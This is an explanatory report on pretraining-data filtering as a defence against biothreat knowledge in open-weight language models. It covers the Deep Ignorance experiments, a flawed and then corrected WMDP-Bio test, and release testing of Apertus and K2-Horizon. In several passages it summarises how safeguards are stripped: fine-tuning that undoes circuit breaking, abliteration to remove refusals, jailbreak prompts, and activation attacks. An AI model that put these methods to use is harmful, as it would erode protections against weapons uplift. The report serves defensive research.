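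The other models were probably more dangerous than their scores suggested. OpenAI used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around refusals, to make them answer the most dangerous questions. But it did not fine-tune them or give them web browsing for that test, while gpt-oss had both. This makes it more likely that gpt-oss added little to what was already available.

If every developer reasons this way, each can release a model slightly more capable than the last and correctly say that it adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could gradually reach High without any single large step, and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Greenblatt agrees that overall risk is more relevant to avoiding a race to the bottom. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High, and a 35% chance for o3, the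 model OpenAI had used for comparison. He still tentatively supported the release, which he expected to save lives in the long run, but estimated that it might also cause around 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation.

Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. A worst-case test would then count against release, and they suggest developers will need other methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. Filtering could be one of those methods, but OpenAI's gpt-oss results give little indication of how well it would work.

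## EleutherAI's Deep Ignorance models: filtering measured against an unfiltered model

In August 2025, the month OpenAI released gpt-oss, ten researchers published a matched comparison of filtered and unfiltered models. OpenAI had not reported such a comparison. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains and publishes language models, led the work with Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute. The team trained one model on ordinary text and others on the same text with weapons-related biology filtered out. All other training settings were identical, so a consistent difference between the models should come from the filter.

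Several leading developers had by then mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data. According to *Deep Ignorance*, which the team revised for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they judged success.

### How the filter works

The team set out to remove "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts about viruses, toxins and laboratory methods that are close to what a weapon-maker would need but fairly harmless in themselves. Choosing this target let the team describe its methods openly. The filter depends on two collections of scientific papers that WMDP-Bio's creators had already assembled, one of 24,453 papers containing such knowledge and another of 66,360 on general biology.

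The filter's first stage is a blocklist. The team had Llama 3.3 70B pick out specialist terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers and check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They then dropped terms that were also common in general biology. The final list had 6,178 entries, from "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, to everyday laboratory terms such as "inactivated vaccine". A text search flags any document with at least two of these terms. It doesn't need an AI model, so it takes little compute to run over hundreds of millions of documents.

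On a test set, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents with proxy knowledge. It also flagged much harmless text. Llama found proxy knowledge in only about 11% of about 75,000 flagged web pages, even though the team had told it to count borderline cases. The 98% figure may also be too high, because the test documents were scientific papers, AI-written versions of those papers, and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so the test could not reveal hazardous web pages that the list missed.

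The second stage is a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that analyses text rather than writing it. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team added versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, along with the web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier scores each chunk of a flagged document from 0 to 1, and the filter deletes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. This very low threshold reflects the team's preference for removing too much over too little.

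The team combined these stages into two main filters. The strong filter uses only the blocklist and deletes every document it flags, in both pretraining and mid-training. The weak filter does the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it deletes a flagged document only if the classifier also flags it. The name "weak" is slightly misleading, since the two filters differ only in the last 9% of training.

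### What happens to 100,000 documents

The paper's percentages make it possible to follow a typical batch of documents through each filter.

| Step | 100,000 pretraining documents | 100,000 mid-training documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the blocklist | 91,580 | 90,640 |
| Flagged by the blocklist | 8,420 | 9,360 |
| Deleted by the strong filter | 8,420 | 9,360 |
| Deleted by the weak filter | 8,420 | 4,960 |
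| Flagged, but cleared by the classifier in the weak filter | None (no classifier at this stage) | 4,400 |

Suppose the mid-training batch includes three texts that the paper gives in shortened form as examples. A biography of Albert Camus contains no blocked terms, so both filters keep it. A public notice about covering your cough to avoid spreading pathogens contains blocked terms, but the classifier gives it a low score. The weak filter keeps it and the strong filter deletes it. A text on the steps needed to create a pathogen gets a high score, so both filters delete it. The team replaced what the weak filter deleted with more documents that the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still see a similar amount of science.

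Random samples of what the weak filter removed from the mid-training data include a study of hepatitis B patients, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a cancelled college basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Discussion of Covid was a common cause of mistaken removals. The team acknowledges that its filters probably have high false-positive rates.

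Filtering added little computation. Building the full two-stage filter and running it on both pretraining and mid-training data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. The weak filter took 0.61%. Generating training examples for the classifier with Llama accounted for about half of the full filter's total.

Filtering's share was higher when measured in hardware time. The filtering run used 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. The chips were presumably far from fully used during filtering. Even so, a developer can filter a corpus once and train many models on it, and the computation needed for filtering depends on the size of the corpus, not the model. The computation required is therefore a weak reason for a large developer not to filter.

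### The models and the corrected WMDP-Bio test

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, an earlier EleutherAI model. The team trained each one on 500 billion tokens of English web text, from about 410 million documents, and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. Half of the mid-training data was new web text, and nearly a quarter was scientific papers. The team included this much science so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for filtering to make a difference. For the filtered models, the team repeated some documents to replace the deleted text and reach the same 550 billion tokens.

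The Deep Ignorance training runs are small by commercial standards. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 65 times as many tokens. The models are base models, with no instruction or refusal training. EleutherAI published 18 of them, most with intermediate checkpoints.

The team found a serious problem with WMDP-Bio, which it had planned to use to measure hazardous knowledge. Random guessing should score about 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. When the team showed three other models the answer choices without the questions, the models still chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. A model can therefore do well on the original test by recognising what correct answers tend to look like, a skill that filtering cannot remove.

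The team made two corrected versions. For the first, it removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question text. Independent random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions. The remaining 868 questions form the "robust" multiple-choice test.

The second version, called "cloze", doesn't show the model the list of options. The team gives the model the question four times, each time followed by a different answer, and calculates the probability the model assigns to that answer, adjusted for length so that short answers aren't favored. The answer with the highest adjusted probability counts as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make sense only when all the options are shown, such as questions with "Both A and C" as an answer.

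The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the original test, with 73.3% on the 405 guessable questions and 43.2% on the rest. The gap is just as clear in stronger models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 72.4% on the original test, 64.6% on the robust version and 46.3% on the cloze version. High WMDP-Bio scores in other studies, including those that Dombrowski and colleagues reported for the Llama-3 family, may therefore overstate models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

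The filter might also have deleted exam-style text, so the filtered models could have scored lower because they were worse at multiple-choice questions, not because they lacked biology knowledge. To check, the team further trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 100,000 multiple-choice items. Both gained about 2 percentage points on the robust test, and the difference between them hardly changed.

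### Scores before anyone tampers with the models

The team compared filtering with two defences that developers can add after pretraining. The main one was circuit breaking. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. Circuit breaking trains small sets of extra weights at several layers to leave the activations alone on harmless text but push them in an unrelated direction on hazardous text, which scrambles the information that later layers need. A model with this defence tends to respond incoherently on the forbidden subject rather than refuse.

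The other defence combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which the team disturbed the model's activations to provoke unwanted answers and trained it to behave well anyway.

EleutherAI's model card lists the following scores. Lower is better on the two biothreat tests. The general score averages four tests, which cover academic knowledge, everyday physical reasoning, reading and common sense.

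| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |
| Weak filter, with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 30.0% | 23.9% | 58.0% |

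With either filter, the model scored roughly at the level of guessing on the cloze test, but it kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice test. The filtered models may have used shortcuts there that the team's correction missed, or used ordinary biology knowledge to rule out wrong answers. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score more than filtering did, so these scores alone give little reason to prefer filtering.

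General ability held up well under filtering. The weakly filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one, but most of this gain came from a single test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which scores varied a lot between models. On MMLU, a broad academic exam, the weak filter made almost no difference and the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points. The team claims no visible loss only for abilities unrelated to biology. MMLU has 57 subjects, so losses in a few of them would barely change the average, even if those few matter to a vaccine researcher.

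The results also suggest that a much narrower filter might be enough. The team trained another model with an "extra weak" filter, which used the classifier throughout and deleted a document only if its score passed 0.5. This removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of mid-training documents. The model scored 38.0% on multiple choice and 29.4% on cloze, so the filter achieved more than half of the strong filter's effect with about a ninth of the pretraining deletions. The paper does not report fine-tuning attacks on this model, which would be the important test for an open release.

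### Fine-tuning attacks

For the main attack, the team trained each model further on the same 24,453 hazardous papers that WMDP's creators had assembled. The models went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights after a batch of 16 passages. The team ran the attack four times per model, twice adjusting all of the weights and twice training only a small add-on, a method that needs less computing power and that many hobbyists use.

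This attack was demanding because WMDP-Bio's questions are based on papers in this collection.

According to EleutherAI's blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model defended with circuit breaking returned to its original level of biothreat knowledge after only a small amount of tampering. The filtered models also gained biothreat knowledge, but remained noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. By comparison, Dombrowski and colleagues had removed most refusals from Llama models with 51 examples, which took far less effort. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering improved on existing post-training defences by more than a factor of ten.

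"Resisting 10,000 steps" means only that the filtered models stayed below the unfiltered baseline for that long, and they were learning throughout the attack. The team stopped at 10,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much more training would have closed the gap. The blog post claims only resistance, which slows an attacker down, and not robustness, which would hold against any amount of good data.

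Further training did teach the filtered models some of the missing material, though slowly. Casper therefore went too far in a University of Oxford press statement when he said the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

The difference was even clearer when the team trained the models on Wikipedia articles instead of hazardous papers. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, while the filtered models' biothreat scores didn't change. Companies routinely adapt open-weight models to their own documents, so a company could disable circuit breaking by accident and then share the modified model.

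The team also trained the filtered model on text that the filter had removed, which OpenAI did not do in its worst-case test of gpt-oss. They used the 80,000 deleted mid-training documents that the classifier had scored highest. Training on these documents restored less knowledge than training on the same number of tokens from the WMDP papers, probably because even high-scoring documents contained much text irrelevant to the test. An attacker with all the deleted text might do better, and the team withheld that text as a precaution.

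The best defence depended on the attack. When the team put 16 example questions and answers in the prompt, filtered models resisted better than the unfiltered model but worse than those with circuit breaking. Filtering did better on average against a computer-generated string of characters designed to draw out correct answers. The team also altered the models' activations directly. This attack worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but failed on the cloze test, which suggests that it mostly taught the models to exploit the answer format.

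Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to attacks that use example questions or alter its activations, and possibly slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. The two methods seem to complement each other, although filtering provided most of the protection against fine-tuning.

One attempt to improve on filtering failed. The team reasoned that a model might be harder to retrain if it had learned false biology instead of none. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with either errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice or obvious nonsense, then added the rewrites to the mid-training data. The models relearned slightly more slowly on the multiple-choice test, but the method had no overall benefit, and their biothreat scores often rose. The team suspects that even false biology text made the models more familiar with the subject and so better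 at guessing.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

To measure how well filtered models can use hazardous text in a prompt, the team tested them on 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of hazardous papers. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, while the open-book version added the abstract containing the answer, as a search tool might if it found exactly the right paper.

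The filtered models scored close to random guessing on the closed-book version of the test, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given the abstract. This suggests that filtering had removed the facts but left the models able to understand biology text given to them.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with processing the subject, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly even when the answer was in the prompt. But anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model before prompting it. When the team combined fine-tuning with the open-book test, none of the defences worked, including filtering and circuit breaking together. For a public model, this combined attack is the realistic one because the attacker controls both the weights and the prompt. The fine-tuning also only has to disable circuit breaking, rather than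 teach the model all of the missing biology.

A longer version of *Deep Ignorance* argued in a 2025 footnote that this weakness might not matter much, because an attacker with a search tool that can find the hazardous text can read it without the model. The model would then add little uplift.

The argument fits the team's test fairly well. The team had asked Claude to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand, so the model answering them was doing something its user could also do. The results of Meta's 2024 uplift tests of Llama 3 were also consistent with the argument.

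But finding a document is often easier than using it. A stronger model could combine dozens of papers, notice that two protocols conflict, explain technical language to a novice, or work out why an experiment failed. With web search, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scored above experts on questions about creating biological threats, which most novices with the same search tool presumably could not do. The footnote's argument therefore becomes less convincing as models improve at reasoning, even if their filters work perfectly. O'Brien later wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he could have made the risks of open-weight models clearer.

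Because models can learn in context, the developer of a closed model could train it without hazardous biology and connect it to a restricted library only for trusted users, such as vetted vaccine researchers. The developer can't limit access this way once the weights are public.

### How far the results carry

The comparison gives good evidence that filtering caused the drop in biothreat scores. The models shared an architecture, training settings and total number of tokens, and several versions of the filter all lowered both scores. Smaller differences are less reliable, since the team appears to have trained only one model for each setting. The strong filter removed more text than the weak one, but its model scored slightly higher on the multiple-choice test, probably because of noise.

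The team also had unusually good material for building a filter. It used the collection of papers from which WMDP's creators had written the test questions, both to derive the blocklist and to train the classifier, so the filter closely targeted the knowledge that the test measures. A developer worried about some other hazard may not have thousands of expert-selected papers, and its filter could miss more. The same overlap also made the fine-tuning attack unusually strong, so it doesn't bias every result in favour of filtering.

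Model size is a bigger concern. The unfiltered model scored only 36.3% on the cloze test, about 11 points above guessing, so it had learned little that filtering could have prevented. A model with 100 billion parameters and many trillions of training tokens might learn a fact from one or two passages that the filter missed, or infer it from general biology. It might also relearn faster during an attack. But a larger model might also depend more on the text that a filter removes, and so lose more. The results from the 6.9-billion-parameter models don't show which effect would be stronger.

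The Deep Ignorance filters removed more than 8% of pretraining documents and produced an obvious drop, which makes it somewhat more likely that OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss was narrow. But gpt-oss-120b is much larger than the Deep Ignorance models, so the comparison is loose.

Even in its corrected form, WMDP-Bio tests whether a model knows certain facts, not whether it can plan a project or help someone through a failed experiment. A model that scores at chance could still be useful for those tasks if someone supplied the facts. The team studied only English text and only biology. It expects the method to work for other subjects but did not test any. Hazardous material may be harder to separate from ordinary material in chemistry and computer security than in biology.

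The team also tested whether filtering can change behaviour rather than remove knowledge. It used two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another research group, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Without an attack, the filtered model did not comply with harmful requests, while the unfiltered one sometimes did. When the prompt included examples of compliance, the filtered model scored 0.85 on a scale of harmful compliance and the unfiltered one 0.67. Fine-tuning brought both to about 0.55. To explain these results, the team hypothesizes that a model needs precise facts to give useful instructions about a virus, and that those facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas almost any text can teach it to be rude or obliging.

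The fine-tuning attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. That would cost about $170 at $5 per chip-hour, the price used in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The team points out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run 10,000.

Suitable training text would probably cost more. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover several subjects using fairly harmless material, cost more than $200,000 to create. The team estimates that a comparable biology collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require substantial expert help, and a truly dangerous one might be harder to assemble. But an attacker may not need such a polished collection. The team did not test training on a cheap, messy set of papers gathered with a search engine and a capable AI assistant.

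## Projects that publish their training data

Deep Ignorance could count what its filters removed because it started from text that was already public. Most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data, but fully open projects do, so anyone can search it for dangerous biology without relying on the developer's description. The filters these projects describe mostly target toxic text, personal data and poor writing.

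### What the open projects filter

EleutherAI published the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources, at the end of 2020, and later trained its Pythia models on it. For variety, EleutherAI included biomedical papers from PubMed Central alongside web pages, books and code, which would have given a hazard filter plenty of material to check.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, built a corpus called Dolma for its OLMo models. It removed duplicates and low-quality pages, masked personal details such as email addresses, and ran classifiers for hate speech and sexual content. Ai2 has since released OLMo 3 with a new version of Dolma. For its small SmolLM models, Hugging Face relied heavily on web pages that a classifier had rated as educational, a method that may favour well-written virology papers. The Common Pile, a 2025 successor to the Pile, contains only public-domain and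 openly licensed text, and its builders also filtered it for toxicity and personal data.

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, the October 2026 version of two fully open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, then continued pretraining on text, images and audio.

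The Apertus team removes personal information and toxic text, and uses no paywalled sources. It also applies opt-outs retroactively, so if a website's owner tells crawlers to stay away this year, the team drops copies of the same pages from earlier years. The team does not mention filtering for weapons or hacking in the section on pretraining data. For images and audio, it mostly kept whatever filtering the dataset publishers had done. It also blocked downloads from addresses on security blacklists, but only to protect the supercomputing centre's network.

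The team tested each new text source by substituting it for 30% of the data in the last phase of a small training run. It kept a source only if the resulting model improved, and medical sources had to improve results on medical tests. These rules select for useful knowledge but include no check on whether a source also teaches the model something dangerous.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six fully open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 375 billion parameters. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data, which extends its earlier TxT360 corpus with two more web crawls, public code and mathematics datasets, and text in 17 languages.

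About 10 trillion of the tokens that the K2 Team trained on are synthetic, which makes hazard filtering harder. The team based some of this text on documents retrieved from an index of 994 million web documents, so a dangerous document could reappear in different words. A developer would need to filter the source documents before generating text from them, or check the output too. The team released the tools for regenerating the mid-training and post-training data. Someone who uses them may get text that is similar to the original data but not necessarily the same, so these stages are harder to audit.

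### Testing Apertus 1.5 without its refusals

Xu and colleagues accept, citing *Deep Ignorance*, that users can remove refusals from published weights, so they tested the models without refusals before release. They used abliteration, which finds and suppresses a pattern in the model's activations associated with refusing. The resulting copies comply with dangerous requests but retain the original models' knowledge.

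For the tests on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons, the testers assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker who wants to make a weapon at home and asks the model how. They excluded the production of biological weapons, which needs specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons, whose components are hard to obtain and assemble. They considered such tests important for frontier models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized one. They worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. With the ordinary versions, they pretended over several conversations that their interest was innocent.

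The abliterated copies, which had their refusals removed, produced realistic-looking recipes, but none of those examined contained enough information to make a weapon at home, and none went beyond what is on the web. In separate tests of dual-use and military knowledge, neither the ordinary nor the abliterated models provided anything useful. Spiez Laboratory, part of Switzerland's civil protection office, received early access to evaluate CBRNE capabilities. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland found the models of limited use for hacking, and much less useful than other common open-weight models.

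Xu and colleagues judged the models safe to release. They describe the main defence against malicious use as "capability limitations, rather than alignment". Their results support the claim that alignment is not the main defence. The 8B model complied with only 1.3% of direct harmful requests on one benchmark, but with 31.5% of human-written jailbreak prompts.

The evidence is weakest for biology, the field where hazard filtering has the best experimental support, because the tests left out the making of biological weapons. Abliteration also adds no knowledge, so it doesn't simulate an attacker who trains the model further on weapons text. Xu and colleagues do not report how many CBRNE cases they tried, and they withhold their manual test criteria because these could help malicious users. The full review is available on request. Most readers therefore cannot check this part of the work, although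 the project publishes almost everything else.

The argument from limited capability also weakens as the models improve. On WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test that includes WMDP-Bio, the 8B model rose from 51.4% to 53.5% between versions, and the 70B model from 54.9% to 56.7%. Xu and colleagues do not treat either higher or lower scores as better, because the test overlaps with general ability.

Other fully open models are already more capable. The largest K2-Horizon model scored 89.5% on MMLU after mid-training, compared with about 77% for the finished Apertus 70B. Each team ran its own tests, so the gap is approximate, but the K2 Team would find it harder to argue that its model is too weak to help. The team ran 88 sets of chat safety tests, and the largest model averaged 0.976 out of 1 on refusing generally harmful requests. Those tests assume a user on an ordinary chat interface who can't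 alter the weights.

### Searching a public corpus for hazardous text

Anyone can run a hazard classifier over a published corpus, count the flagged documents, and train one model with them and another without them. Deep Ignorance did all of this with public text, although it was building its own models, not auditing someone else's. Its main source was a version of DCLM, an English web corpus, deduplicated by the company Zyphra.

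The team's blocklist flagged about 34.5 million pretraining documents. Far fewer contained hazardous text, since only about 11% of the flagged pages that Llama checked contained relevant knowledge. If those pages were typical, about 3.8 million of the flagged documents, or 0.9% of the corpus, contained such knowledge.

Nearly half of the text in the first two training stages of Apertus 1.5 came from dclm-edu, an educational selection from DCLM. The Apertus models were therefore probably trained on many documents that the Deep Ignorance filters would delete. The share of such documents could be higher than in DCLM as a whole, because educational text includes more science, or lower if the selection favours school-level explanations.

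Anyone could estimate the share of hazardous documents in published training data by running a classifier on a random sample, and a first estimate would take few resources. If about 1% of the documents are hazardous, a sample of 100,000 would be enough to estimate that share to within roughly 0.06 percentage points. The classifier's mistakes would cause more error than the sampling, so someone with the right expertise would have to read some of the flagged documents.

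A surprising test result is hard to interpret without the training corpus. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B scored 45.8% on WMDP in Xu and colleagues' tests, almost 8 points below the Apertus 8B model. But Qwen3.5 9B scored 88% on MMLU in the K2 Team's tests, while the Apertus model scored about 71% in its developers' tests. Alibaba may have filtered its data, or the way the Apertus team scored the test may not suit Qwen. Outsiders can't check the first explanation. OLMo 3 7B also scored below Apertus on WMDP, at 49.8%, but both projects publish their data, so researchers could look for the cause.

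Filtering all 22 trillion tokens used to train four of the K2-Horizon models would take about 116,000 chip-hours at the rate of the Deep Ignorance filtering run. A keyword search alone would take much less computing time.

Most outsiders can't run the full experiment because retraining takes too much compute. The main continued-pretraining stages for the Apertus 8B model took about 225,000 chip-hours, not counting the original pretraining, in which the model probably learned most of its biology. The K2 Team trained two pairs of models on identical batches of data. Comparing the models within a pair can show how size or architecture affects a model, but not what a filter does, because both models saw the same data.

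### The problem with publishing the removed text

A published corpus may contain hazardous text that a filter is meant to keep out of a model. Most of that text is already on the web, and an attacker would have to find the useful documents among hundreds of millions of others. A separate file of removed documents would be more dangerous because an attacker would have far fewer documents to search.

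The Deep Ignorance team released its models, including the unfiltered baseline, but withheld the text it removed from the training data as a precaution. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* links to the project's code and lists the source datasets with their proportions. It does not say whether the finished blocklist and the trained classifier are public.

Keeping deleted text secret is difficult when the source is public. Anyone with the original corpus can recover every deleted document by comparing it with the filtered version or by running the exact filter on it. Since DCLM is public, the deletions stay secret only if the team withholds both the filtered corpus and the working filter. Even then, someone could follow the published method to build a similar filter, although they would first need a comparable collection of hazardous papers. Withholding the deleted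 text therefore means an attacker needs more time and expertise to recover it, but doesn't prevent recovery.

The deleted text may also be less useful to an attacker than it sounds. Most of the 34.5 million documents are probably harmless, and even the highest-scoring deletions from mid-training were less useful for an attack than the WMDP papers. The precaution still seems reasonable, because a better filter would produce a more concentrated collection of hazardous text, and nobody can withdraw a collection after publishing it.

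But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to see what a filter removes by mistake. Deep Ignorance partly addressed this by publishing random samples of the documents its filter removed. If the developer chooses the sample fairly, it reveals common mistakes without releasing the whole collection.

### Filtering as a tool for censorship

A developer could use a safety filter to remove text for political reasons. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that methods for making AI safe are also becoming a "censor's toolkit". Techniques that remove weapons instructions can remove criticism of a government. A censor could use a keyword list to remove text about a particular historical event, or a trained classifier to remove a broader viewpoint. A model that wasn't trained on the text can't repeat it unless someone supplies it later. This durability makes filtering attractive for hazardous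 data, and it would also help a censor.

Ball and Hackemann consider pretraining filtering the hardest of these methods to misuse, since it requires control of the whole training process and a lot of computing power. That limits it to large developers and the governments that can direct them. Their main example comes from a 2024 *Financial Times* article, which reported that Chinese AI companies filter out problematic information and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, has also developed a corpus of approved text.

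Several of their other examples involve later stages. Elon Musk's company apparently changed the political views of its Grok chatbot by editing its hidden instructions, and the Chinese model Yi-large wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then replaced it with a refusal. There is therefore less evidence of censorship through training data than of AI censorship in general. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but with more openness, including the release of training data, at least to independent auditors.

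Their proposal suggests a reply to the objection: removals are visible if the corpus is public. This works fairly well for well-known subjects. A researcher could search the corpus for a list of articles about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and compare the result with an unfiltered web crawl. A large gap would be noticeable even if the developer had never mentioned a filter.

Comparing a corpus with the web won't reveal censorship that happened before anyone crawled the web. According to Ball and Hackemann, Western models also give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text. Open projects also reuse each other's data, so a deletion can spread from one to another. Apertus 1.5 draws on text collections from Hugging Face, NVIDIA and the Institute of Foundation Models, and would inherit any gaps those publishers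 had introduced.

A secret list of deletions weakens the reply further. A developer could add political terms to a confidential weapons blocklist and explain any gap as a safety measure. Outsiders could still search the published remainder for articles they already knew about, so removing coverage of a famous event would be hard to hide. But if eyewitness reports of a government using chemical weapons on its own citizens were missing, outsiders could not tell from the gap alone whether a hazard filter had deleted them by mistake or a censor had deleted them on purpose.

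Independent auditors with access to the deleted documents could draw their own random samples and report how much of the material concerned weapons without publishing it. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that disclosure rules don't solve the problem when a developer is beyond the reach of the law or when the state is the censor. For those cases, they want better tests that detect suppressed information from a model's answers alone. Such tests can reveal a gap in what a model will say, but they could not easily show whether it came from a filter, refusal training or a corpus that never covered the subject.

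## Releasing base models and intermediate checkpoints

When a model doesn't answer a question about weapons, it may lack the knowledge or it may have been trained to refuse. Testing a base model rules out refusal training as the explanation, because a base model has had none. It therefore also has fewer safeguards than any other version of a public model. The only protection built into its weights comes from what the developer left out of the training data.

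The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much safety work can come after pretraining. Beam's developers trained a copy of the pretrained model on safety data, then trained the final model to imitate both this copy and another model that had been through large-scale reinforcement learning. Someone with only the pretrained model would get none of this later work, only the effects of the data filter, which removed duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content. The developers plan to add detection "for individual harms", and their description of the filter doesn't mention weapons.

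Post-training changes a model's refusals much more than its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports WMDP-Bio scores for two small open-weight models before and after post-training. On the cloze version, which hides the answer options, Ai2's OLMo 2 7B scored 42.9% as a base model and 45.4% as an assistant. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 36.2% as a base model and 38.1% as an assistant. The base models already had nearly all the biology knowledge that the test measured in the assistants.

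Some researchers want to start safety training earlier, so that base models also receive some of it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes regularly inserting "safety reflections" into the pretraining text instead of only deleting or rewriting documents. These reflections teach a behaviour but do not remove hazardous facts. Filtering has done little to make models durably refuse harmful requests, so a developer would need to test whether the behaviour survives adversarial fine-tuning.

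### What researchers gain

Outsiders can do their own post-training on a base model, as Ai2 did when it built its Tulu 3 8B assistant on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model. Few outside groups could afford to pretrain a strong model. OpenAI used 2.1 million Nvidia H100 hours to train gpt-oss-120b, more than 130 times the amount used to train one Deep Ignorance model.

Intermediate checkpoints help researchers find out when a model learned something, which they can't do with only the finished model. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints on the same virology questions and see where the scores start to rise. If the training data is public and in a known order, they can also look at the data the model trained on just before that point.

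EleutherAI suggests using its checkpoints to study how filtering affects a model over the course of training, and to compare filtering with methods that remove knowledge afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* notes that researchers know little about how a network that never learned a subject differs internally from one that has only learned to suppress it. Matched checkpoints are well suited to studying this difference. EleutherAI also invites people to attack the models, because there is no standard test of tamper resistance.

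### What developers publish

EleutherAI's earlier Pythia models and Ai2's OLMo models come with many intermediate checkpoints. For Deep Ignorance, EleutherAI published 101 checkpoints from each pretraining run and 11 from each mid-training run, or about one for every 5 billion tokens if they are evenly spaced. The versions with circuit breaking, the defence that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous subjects, have no intermediate checkpoints because the team applied it to finished models. EleutherAI has also begun to upload optimizer states, which let someone resume training from a checkpoint almost as if it had never stopped.

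Companies more often publish a single base model alongside the assistant model, as Google did with Gemma 3 and Alibaba with Qwen2.5-72B. They may also report a base model's test scores without publishing its weights, so the list of downloadable files shows what is public more reliably than the technical report does.

OpenAI released gpt-oss only after post-training. During that stage, it also compressed most of the weights to about 4.25 bits each, so both the additional training and the compression changed the weights that pretraining produced.

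### Deep Ignorance's results by stage

O'Brien's team used its blocklist both alone and together with its classifier, in different combinations across pretraining and mid-training. The team also kept checkpoints from the end of pretraining, before any mid-training. EleutherAI's model card gives these scores, where guessing would yield about 25% and lower is better:

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Robust multiple choice | Cloze |
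|---|---|---|---|
| None | Checkpoint from before mid-training | 38.3% | 36.1% |
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Blocklist | Checkpoint from before mid-training | 33.3% | 25.7% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Checkpoint from before mid-training | 33.5% | 24.7% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% |
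| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% |

Every filtered model that completed both pretraining and mid-training had a filter in both stages, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer filters only one. The model card lists some models with a filter in pretraining and a dash under mid-training. The dash means that those models had no mid-training, not that their mid-training data was unfiltered.

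The unfiltered model scored 36.1% on the cloze test before mid-training and 36.3% after, so during pretraining it had already learned almost everything the test could detect. This is surprising, given how many scientific papers the mid-training data contained.

The multiple-choice score rose by 4.7 points during mid-training, probably in part because the model had practiced the format. About 17% of the mid-training text came from Flan, a collection of instruction exercises that includes many multiple-choice questions. The filtered models also gained 0.7 to 3.2 points on multiple choice, while their cloze scores hardly changed. Differences of a point or two between the filters may be noise.

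The models filtered at both stages scored close to chance on the cloze test both before and after mid-training, so publishing the earlier checkpoint reveals no extra biothreat knowledge that the test can detect.

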